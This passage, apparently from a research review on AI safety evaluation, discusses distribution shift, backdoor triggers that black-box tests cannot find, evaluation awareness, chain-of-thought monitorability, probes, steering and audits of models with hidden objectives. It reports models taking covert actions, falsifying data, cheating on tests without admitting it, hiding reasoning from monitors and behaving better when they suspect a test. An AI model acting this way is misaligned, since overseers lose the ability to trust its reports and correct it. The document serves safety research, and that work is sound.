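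Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across their tests of the single worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

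In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated elicitation probabilities from the model's output probabilities. A black-box evaluator would have to sample each prompt repeatedly, which would take many more queries. Like the rule of three, the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

### When use does not resemble the test

A mismatch between test inputs and real inputs, which statisticians call distribution shift, can make a statistically sound result misleading about real use. If an evaluator tests an assistant with 3,000 short questions in English and customers then use it for long tasks in Portuguese, the 0.1% limit does not apply to those tasks.

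*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) measured the effect of one such mismatch at OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behavior in these replies with the rates in the models' real traffic. The predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11, which is a good result given the age of the chats. But for six behaviors involving tool use and long tasks, such as misrepresenting whether work was complete, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few conversations that involve tools or long tasks.

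The model, like its inputs, can change after testing. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues point out in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that developers keep fine-tuning and updating models after release, and that fine-tuning even on harmless examples can remove safety behavior. They argue that passing black-box tests on one version therefore can't guarantee how the next will behave. The evaluator has to repeat the tests after each update or limit her claim to the version she tested.

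An evaluator may also want to vouch for a system across many different groups or settings. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out how much testing this takes in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of settings. If they overlap, one well-chosen mix of questions can test all of them at once, but this fails when some setting is full of inputs that the mix almost never includes.

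### A model with a hidden context

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies an extreme version of this problem, in which an evaluator has one of two possible models. One is always safe. The other behaves badly only when certain inputs turn on an internal switch. On all other inputs, the two give identical answers. The evaluator doesn't know which model she has and wants to estimate its risk, meaning the average harm it would do in real use.

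| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Chance that a random test query turns the switch on | 1 in 20,000 |
| δ | Share of real inputs that turn it on | 20% |
| L | Extra harm per input when the switch is on, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| m | Number of test queries | 3,000 |

For an evaluator who draws her queries at random from a test distribution, Srivastava proves that no way of turning the answers into an estimate can guarantee an average error below

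(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that no query turns the switch on, in which case the two models look the same. The product δL is the difference in risk between them. When mε is at most 1/6, the bound is at least 5δL/24, or about 0.21δL.

With the example's values, the evaluator has an 86% chance of never turning the switch on. For at least one of the two models, her estimate will be wrong by 4.3 percentage points or more on average. This bound is cautious, since an evaluator who had learned nothing could do no better than guess 10%, halfway between the two possible risks, and would be wrong by 10 points with either model. An evaluator who had the unsafe model and applied the rule of three after a clean run would do even worse, reporting a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate in use was 20%.

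Srivastava uses a random hash function to choose which inputs turn on the switch. These inputs follow no pattern, so earlier answers give the evaluator no clue about where to look next. Even if she chooses each question in light of the previous answers, m queries have at most an mε chance of finding such an input. The resulting bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − mε).

This second bound is much weaker because it contains ε where the first contains δ. In the example, it is about 0.001 percentage points. The random scattering makes the dangerous inputs as rare in use as in testing, so there is no longer a shift between the two. The paper's abstract gives a far stronger bound for adaptive questioning, δL/16, which would be 1.25 percentage points here, but the theorem in the text doesn't support it.

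Srivastava restores the large gap using cryptography. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret, the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, and the switch turns on only if applying the function to one part yields the other. Random test inputs almost never match. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use holds the trapdoor and makes every input match, so δ is 1. An evaluator with any realistic amount of computing power can do barely better than a coin toss at telling the safe model from the unsafe one, even with a very large number of queries.

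The result depends on the evaluator being unable to compute the function even in the easy direction, since otherwise she could immediately produce a matching pair. Because she can compute neither direction, the switch works much like a long secret password. The theorem is therefore relevant to a developer who intends to deceive and has some control over the inputs the system receives in use. It has little bearing on accidental faults.

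### The white-box result and its assumptions

The paper contrasts these limits with what an evaluator could do by looking inside the model. She has a probe that reports whether the switch is on. Let α₁ be the share of switched-on cases that it flags and α₀ the share of ordinary cases that it correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is γ = α₁ + α₀ − 1, which is 0 for a probe that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. According to the theorem, she can estimate the risk to within e, with a probability of at least 1 − η, if she has

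(18/(γ²e²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from testing and as many again from real use. A probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases has γ = 0.8. To get within 5 percentage points with 95% probability, she would need about 62,000 inputs of each kind. With γ = 0.2 she would need almost a million. The rarity ε doesn't appear in the formula, and Srivastava concludes that white-box probing bypasses the black-box barrier.

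That comparison is uneven because the white-box evaluator receives a random sample of inputs from real use and the black-box evaluator does not. With the same sample, the black-box evaluator could run the inputs through the model and grade the answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, implies that about 740 inputs would be enough for the same accuracy. In the example, where a fifth of real inputs turn on the switch, she would have a 95% chance of seeing the bad behavior within 14 inputs. Most of the white-box evaluator's advantage in the theorem therefore seems to come from the real inputs rather than the probe.

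A more basic problem is that the proof corrects the measured harm for the probe's mistakes with a formula that holds only in special cases. With the same 90% probe and a model that does harm on exactly the 10% of real inputs that turn on its switch, the true risk is 10%, but the paper's estimate would settle at about 1.2% however much data the evaluator collected. She could solve the underlying equations correctly, so a sound version of the theorem probably exists, with different sample sizes.

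Even a corrected theorem would require a probe of known quality. To measure α₁, the evaluator needs examples where she knows the switch is on, and finding those was the original problem. There are few replies to the paper, but a summary on the blog *אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם* also notes this circularity and otherwise accepts the results.

The black-box bounds depend critically on the assumption about how rarely test queries turn on the switch. If they did so 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, the first bound would fall from 4.3 points to 0.25. Srivastava acknowledges that the models are worst cases and that ordinary training may not produce anything like them, but someone can certainly build one. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Meta's Llama-3 that responds to signs of being tested. Standard black-box audits could not distinguish it from a well-behaved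 model, and more sampling would not have helped as long as the model could recognize the test.

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and its errors are a reason not to rely on its exact figures. The general conclusion has better support. In a paper at ICML, a peer-reviewed conference, Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for claims about every possible input. Suppose a program accepts any string of 40 ones and zeros, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. With 270,000 queries, no black-box method can reliably tell a program that never fails from one that fails on a million inputs, even if the program is quite simple. Wu and colleagues expect the same for neural networks but haven't proved it.

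A few random tests can be enough if the evaluator knows that the program calculates a parity, which is whether some fixed subset of the input's digits contains an odd number of ones. A program that uses the wrong subset gives wrong answers on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss the error less than once in a million times. This works because the evaluator knows in advance that any error affects many inputs, and nobody has comparable knowledge about language models.

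### Getting more from black-box tests

One way to make tests more like actual use is to build them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies, and the researchers compared the counts with real traffic after release.

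In the 13 cases where a behavior's rate changed by at least half from one model to the next and both methods gave a prediction, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but not better on average, partly because many rates had hardly moved.

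Its largest error was on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses a search tool as a calculator. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. The conversations were realistic enough, but the simulated software differed from the real software, and they trace most of their largest errors to those differences. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

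Only the developer has those conversations, but outsiders can use the public WildChat data. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the models' reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. An outside evaluator who sees only outputs can therefore predict many failure rates in ordinary chat to within roughly a factor of four. There is no equivalent public data for AI agents yet.

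Realistic sampling is an inefficient way to find very rare failures, so an evaluator can use automated search for those. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates long artificial conversations to draw out deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehavior. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could make such searches more efficient by indicating which of several attacking models should get more computing time. Search works when failures follow a pattern, as they usually do in practice, but it can't work on Srivastava's randomly scattered inputs. A search that finds nothing also doesn't give a failure rate, because the rule of three needs a random sample and a search doesn't sample at random.

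It is also unclear how much search and realistic sampling differ in what they measure. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by their behavior on WildChat, and the order was almost the same as in published Petri results, with a rank correlation of 0.97. They suggest that everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehavior. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case a good score would be weaker evidence against deception than it appears.

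Monitoring after release avoids distribution shift because it evaluates the system in actual use. If nobody sees a failure in ten million monitored uses, the rule of three limits the failure rate to 3 in ten million, provided that the monitor would have caught every failure. If the monitor catches only a fifth of failures, the limit rises to 15 in ten million, which is still nearly 700 times lower than the limit from 3,000 clean tests. OpenAI also learned through monitoring that its forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. But monitoring detects failures only after users have encountered them, which may be acceptable for a misused search tool but not for a failure that must never happen.

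## Gray-box access: reasoning text, probabilities and modified models

An evaluator who can't wait for monitoring after release has to learn more from the tests she runs beforehand. Gray-box access can help, but it comes in several kinds, and a developer may grant one and refuse the rest. The kinds she has determine what she can rule out.

### Output probabilities

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI audits, treats access to log-probabilities (the logarithms of output probabilities) separately from plain queries. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can calculate how likely the model is to produce an exact text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a worrying sentence has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, given the tokens before it. The sentence's probability is then 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The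 evaluator would need about 210,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once, but she can get its probability with one query if the interface returns probabilities for text she supplies.

That rules out a higher rate for one wording of one answer, and a harmful answer may have thousands of wordings. Reasoning models add another difficulty, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning text r that comes before it:

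P(answer) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(answer | r)

The evaluator can't add up a harmful answer's probability over every possible reasoning text, so she has to sample some texts and average the probabilities that follow them. The answer might be almost impossible after most texts and almost certain after one in a thousand. In that case she still has to find rare events by sampling, although each sample gives her more information than a plain answer would.

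### Models with fewer safeguards

When a model refuses to answer questions, its score can understate its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, well below the expert baseline of 80%. But Astra had declined to answer some questions fully, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The percentages imply that it got 38 questions right, got 6 wrong and did not fully answer 16. An outsider who could query only this version would know that its ability lay between the two scores, a range that includes the expert baseline.

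A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, would answer the 16 questions and remove most of the doubt. Evaluators don't always need such a version. On two similar tests in the same document, the way OpenAI counted refusals didn't change whether Astra was above the expert threshold. It was above on one test and below on the other.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives another reason to test such versions: safety training may suppress a tendency to deceive or to seek power without removing it. Findings about tendencies are harder to carry over to the released model than findings about knowledge. The released version very likely shares any dangerous knowledge the helpful-only version has, but if the helpful-only version deceives its users, the training it lacks may be what stops the released version from doing so. Finding deception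 in the helpful-only version therefore shows the evaluator how much depends on that training, but not whether the training worked.

### Fine-tuning through an interface

Fine-tuning can help when removing refusals doesn't, either because the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or because the evaluator hasn't found the right way to ask. The evaluator sends the company questions with correct answers, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the evaluator queries that copy without receiving the weights.

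Suppose the original scores 40% and the copy, after training on 50 examples, scores 85% on new questions. Fifty examples can't teach much of a difficult subject, so the ability was probably there already. If the copy still scores 40%, that is good evidence that prompting or reluctance alone didn't cause the low score. A rise to 85% after 50,000 examples would be ambiguous, because the training might have taught the subject. To check, the evaluator can train a model known to lack the ability on the same examples and see whether it improves as much.

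The fine-tuning interface can also cause a null result. A company might screen out some training examples, limit the amount of training or adjust only a small add-on to the weights, and an evaluator who doesn't know this could mistake a weak intervention for a missing ability. She also can't reliably judge the original model's behavior from the fine-tuned copy, because even harmless fine-tuning can remove safety behavior, as Bakman and colleagues pointed out.

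### Evaluation awareness

Black-box results are not sure to reflect how a model would behave in practice if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, and behaves differently when it detects a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued in 2024 that black-box results are sure to reflect behavior in practice. That assumption is reasonable for software that responds only to the content of a request.

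Evaluators mainly detect this awareness by reading raw reasoning text, because models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an OpenAI study that November looked for such remarks from six models. Depending on the model, they appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test. They also appeared when nobody was testing the models, in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions studied from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

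How much a model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a clean result depends on which runs it affects. Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials and writes in half of them that it may be in a test. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, those 1,500 runs give no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. The rule of three then applies only to the other 1,500, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises modestly, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The loss is much greater if the model becomes suspicious in exactly the scenarios where it would otherwise misbehave, because the remaining runs then cover only scenarios where it would have behaved well anyway. An evaluator who sees only outputs can't tell how many runs to discount or which ones they are.

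### The experiment on o3

Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether this suspicion changes what a model does. They edited the reasoning text of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and measured how often it took covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that matters to its task. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the passages about being in an evaluation, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

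The two starting rates probably differ because the researchers made the two edits to different sets of runs, since only a text that mentions an evaluation can have the mention removed. If so, o3 took covert actions about 24% of the time when its reasoning lacked the suspicion, whether it was missing from the start or the researchers had deleted it. Inserting the suspicion had only about half the effect that the gap between the two starting rates would suggest. Perhaps a passage inserted by someone else affects the model less than one it wrote itself.

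An evaluator with output-only access would have seen only the overall rate of covert actions and could not have separated out the runs in which o3 suspected a test. If she could read the reasoning but not edit it, she could separate those runs but would not know why they differed, because the scenarios that look artificial might also offer less temptation. Editing the reasoning rules out that explanation because the scenario stays the same. An evaluator who sees only outputs could try to imitate the edit by stating in the prompt that the situation is real, but that changes the input, and she couldn't check whether the model had accepted the claim.

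Evaluation awareness hid o3's covert actions only partly. At the observed rate of 13.2%, an evaluator who could recognize them would have a 95% chance of seeing one within 22 runs, but she would have underestimated the true rate by almost half. If a model had stopped misbehaving completely whenever it suspected a test, she would have seen no misbehavior.

Apollo Research met this problem again when it tested Astra before release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning text mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given those rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Access to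 the reasoning text lowered the confidence that the evaluators could justify, because it showed that their tests were less able to detect misbehavior than the outputs suggested.

OpenAI had Astra and Sol each continue 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company, and its monitor flagged 53% fewer serious problems in Astra's work than in Sol's. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had written about being evaluated, the reduction was about 57%, so written suspicion doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehavior, because OpenAI judged misbehavior in these tasks from the models' reasoning text and reports that Astra's text is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra may also have suspected it was being evaluated without writing so, which evaluators can look for only in a model's activations.

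### Faithful and monitorable reasoning

A reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Monitorability is a more practical standard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a text can be monitorable without being completely faithful. For example, it can include irrelevant passages or leave out reasoning on harmless tasks. Monitoring fails if the model writes no reasoning or writes it in a form that the reader can't decode. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all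 the reasoning that the answer required).

The best-known test of faithfulness is from April 2025. According to Exame, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a related experiment, models rewarded for following hints to wrong answers often wrote false justifications for those answers.

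These percentages may make the texts look less faithful than they are. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never names it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. But an evaluator looking for a specific influence, such as the user's politics, still has reason to worry, because that influence may shape a text that never mentions it.

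A model can also cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (July 2026) reported that AISI had run five leading models through 475 tests each. All five cheated, often without writing anything about it in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterward, fewer than half of their answers both named what they had done and called it wrong. So although an explicit plan to cheat is strong evidence that a model cheated, reasoning with no sign of cheating is only weak evidence that it didn't.

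Task difficulty is a better reason to trust the reasoning text. If a model can't carry out a harmful plan without working it through in writing, the plan has to appear in what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this necessity from a model's propensity to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A change in training could remove the propensity at any time, while the necessity lasts until the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning.

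That point has moved quickly. AISI measures it with competition mathematics problems, which it grades by how long they would take a strong student. Before Astra's release, AISI estimated that Astra could solve 30.9-minute problems half the time without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) gives AISI's December figures as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the earlier models. AISI warned that its first estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Outside evaluators may find the result hard to check, because OpenAI does not plan to offer customers a setting that turns the reasoning off.

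### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In OpenAI's standard tests, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. Only the first share corresponds to detection power, and some of the differences OpenAI found between Astra and its predecessor came from the second.

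Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor saw only the reasoning. It also generally scored lower when the monitor saw everything, but higher when the monitor saw only actions. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning texts, some empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when both models wrote at length. It persisted in two test settings because Astra justified answers influenced by a planted cue with plausible reasons that seemed independent of the cue, much as the models in Anthropic's hint experiment had done.

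Under instructions to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, although OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

An evaluator can misread even a faithful transcript. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain why or say how many records there were. AISI suggested that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, and the other model's justifications may also have swayed the monitor.

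This result does not mean that gray-box access can lower d, which refers to the best possible testing. An evaluator with the reasoning text can always run one monitor that reads it and another that doesn't, then investigate whatever either flags. In the simulation, that would have caught at least 81% of the violations, but with more false alarms. An evaluator who instead replaced her old monitor with one that read everything would have done worse than before, despite having better access.

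### How much detection power rises

None of these experiments measures d for gray-box testing as a whole, but the earlier illustration can show what the gain depends on. In that illustration, output tests had a d of 0.4 because 60% of faulty systems misbehaved only in conditions that the tests never created. Suppose that half of that 60% behave well because they detect the test, and the other half misbehave only in response to a trigger that no test contains. Reasoning text can help with the first half but can't do much about the second, because a model's reasoning may show no sign of the fault until the trigger appears.

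Suppose also that ordinary reasoning text would expose 70% of the models that behave well because they detect the test, but only 10% of them if training had taught them to leave such thoughts out. With a 5% prior, the ceilings are as follows.

| Evidence | d | Trust ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.40 | 96.9% |
| Reasoning text that training has not distorted | 0.61 | 98.0% |
| Reasoning text that training has distorted | 0.43 | 97.1% |
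| Reasoning text, with even odds of either | 0.52 | 97.5% |

The last row describes most outside evaluators. They can read the text but can't see how the developer trained the model that wrote it. For claims about abilities, helpful-only versions and fine-tuning may raise d by more than this, and their value depends less on whether the reasoning text is honest.

Evaluators can measure how training affects a model's controllability, meaning how well it can follow instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning. High controllability is a bad sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead a monitor. In OpenAI's March 2026 study *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, most models complied with such instructions less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their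 own reasoning*. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, reduced the figure further.

Six months later, OpenAI looked at reasoning texts of about 1,000 tokens and found that GPT-5.5 had complied in 1.7% of them, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. This time, controllability had increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still looking for the cause but was fairly confident that it had not put significant pressure on the reasoning text by grading it directly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found in November that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. Better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and AISI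 has seen the same trend in its tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Outsiders will find it harder to establish whether a developer has graded the reasoning text. If training penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or only to stop writing about it, and in either case the text won't mention cheating. A developer might grade the text with good intentions. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that process supervision, a proposed safety method that gives feedback on a model's reasoning steps, may require training the text.

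A developer can also grade a model's reasoning by mistake. OpenAI discovered that it had done this to some models during reinforcement learning, investigated, and concluded that the effects on monitorability were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Before the discovery, OpenAI could have sincerely assured an evaluator that it had not graded any reasoning.

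## White-box access: what weights and activations add

An evaluator who doubts a model's reasoning text can examine the activations the model computes while writing it. Training that grades the text affects the activations less directly, so they may hold information that no longer appears in the text. White-box access also lets her change the activations, use gradients to search for failures, and retrain the model however she likes.

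### Four techniques

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model recognizes tests. To train a probe, she writes pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, except that one prompt in each pair says it is a test. She runs the model on all of them and records the activations at one layer. The simplest probe comes from the difference between two averages. If μ₁ is the average activation for the prompts that mention a test and μ₀ is the average for the rest, then

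w = μ₁ − μ₀

and the score of a new activation h is w · h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. With μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 2), w is (2, −1). The averages themselves score 5 and 0, so she might set the cutoff halfway, at 2.5. A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores 4, which suggests that the model has recognized a test.

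The probe may instead have learned an incidental difference between the prompts, such as the word "test". She therefore tries it on prompts with different wording, and on ordinary conversations to see how often it gives a false alarm.

Steering changes the activations while the model is running. The evaluator adds a multiple of w at each step:

h′ = h + αw

With α = −0.5, the activation above becomes (1.5, 1.5) and scores 1.5, below the cutoff. The later layers compute from the changed numbers, so she can see whether the model behaves worse once its activations no longer indicate a test. She also has to steer in random directions for comparison, because any disturbance might change behavior. Apollo Research and OpenAI had a similar aim when they edited o3's reasoning text, but steering can also alter test awareness that never appears in the text.

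An evaluator can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. The model represents each input token as a list of numbers, e. If g is the gradient of a harmful answer's log-probability with respect to those numbers, replacing the token with one whose list is e′ changes the log-probability by roughly g · (e′ − e). A 20-token passage and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow about two million single swaps. With one gradient calculation, the evaluator can rank them all by estimated effect, run the model on only the most promising ones, and then repeat the process. A successful search proves that a failure is possible, though the input may be gibberish that no user would type. As with black-box searches, finding nothing doesn't give a failure rate. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also describe using gradients to find which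 parts of an input most influenced a decision. If a person's gender or race consistently ranks high, the model may be discriminating.

With full fine-tuning, the evaluator chooses the training objective, which weights to change and how long to train, and she can test the model at every stage. If an ability does not appear, she knows that no company interface filtered her examples or cut the training short.

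### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only what the evaluator thought to look for. Other tools describe an activation without the evaluator having to choose what to look for first. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activation into a small number of components, called features, which people or models label from the texts that activate each one most strongly. A natural language autoencoder describes the activation in sentences.

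Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for keeping the reconstruction error small, on the theory that a text good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of its information. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

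FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

Nothing in this training rewards true statements, and the verbalizer often invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the input and found them more reliable when they described broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred over several neighboring tokens. They could check only claims about the input this way, because nobody has an independent record of what a model suspects or intends.

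### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a verbalizer to look for evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words. It used transcripts from automated audits, in which software puts the model through simulated situations, and removed those where the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer to one token per turn, just before the model began its reply, and graded both the verbalizer's explanation and the written reply for signs of awareness. The system card reports awareness in 7.6% of turns in total, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, gives the breakdown from its chart.

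| Sign of evaluation awareness | Share of audit turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Apollo Research cites rates of 6.5% for unverbalized awareness and 0.8% for verbalized awareness, but both figures exclude turns where the model wrote about being evaluated and the verbalizer also found awareness. With those turns included, the model wrote about being evaluated in 1.1% of turns, and the verbalizer found awareness in 6.8%, about six times as many.

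The table also shows that the verbalizer flagged only about a quarter of the turns in which the model wrote that it might be in a test (0.3 out of 1.1). It read a single token before the reply began, so it couldn't detect a suspicion that arose later. If it missed unwritten suspicion equally often, the true rate would be around 25% of turns. This estimate is rough because it relies on small, rounded percentages, but it suggests that 6.8% could be far too low.

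When counted by conversation, unverbalized awareness appeared in 28.7% of cases. It also appeared in most full investigations, partly because a few ended with a debriefing that openly discussed evaluation. As a control, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of real internal coding work, with about 2,700 turns. The verbalizer flagged seven of those turns, or 0.3%, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 6.5%. Anthropic cautions that the false-alarm rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes, which the audits resemble more closely. A probe Anthropic built from contrasting prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

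To find out whether the awareness affected behavior, Anthropic steered an earlier version of the model away from three internal directions, which represented recognizing a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. For comparison, it steered along unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Suppressing the awareness moderately increased misbehavior, mostly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

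So the ordinary tests made this version look somewhat better than it was, but the experiment uncovered no serious hidden misconduct. The experiment may understate the problem, because Anthropic had to keep the steering weak enough to avoid garbled output, so some of the awareness may have survived. The awareness persists in newer models, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading as significant and "not always verbalized".

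### The 16% figure

Apollo Research follows the Mythos Preview figures with a rate of 16% from natural language autoencoders. That rate comes from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, so it does not show an increase. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports it for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

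Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also counted differently. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation of any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. This rule makes a high rate easy to reach. If each token had an independent 0.35% chance of a false alarm, about 16% of transcripts would be flagged by chance (1 − 0.9965⁵⁰ ≈ 0.16).

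The controls suggest that the real chance is lower. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations on Anthropic's chat service and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

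Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the measure changes when it should. Steering the model toward evaluation awareness raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one, although some of the drops were within the noise. But on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had stated in its text. It found no sign of the suspicion even in tokens right next to where the model had written it. The paper recommends using the rates to compare evaluations, because a rate of 16% doesn't mean the model was 16% sure it was being tested.

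### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers have no ground truth for evaluation awareness. To learn how much white-box access helps, they have planted faults in models and asked auditors to find them.

Anthropic's 2025 audit game used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The developers trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe because the graders supposedly liked chocolate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* notes that the team that failed had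 only black-box access. The game didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

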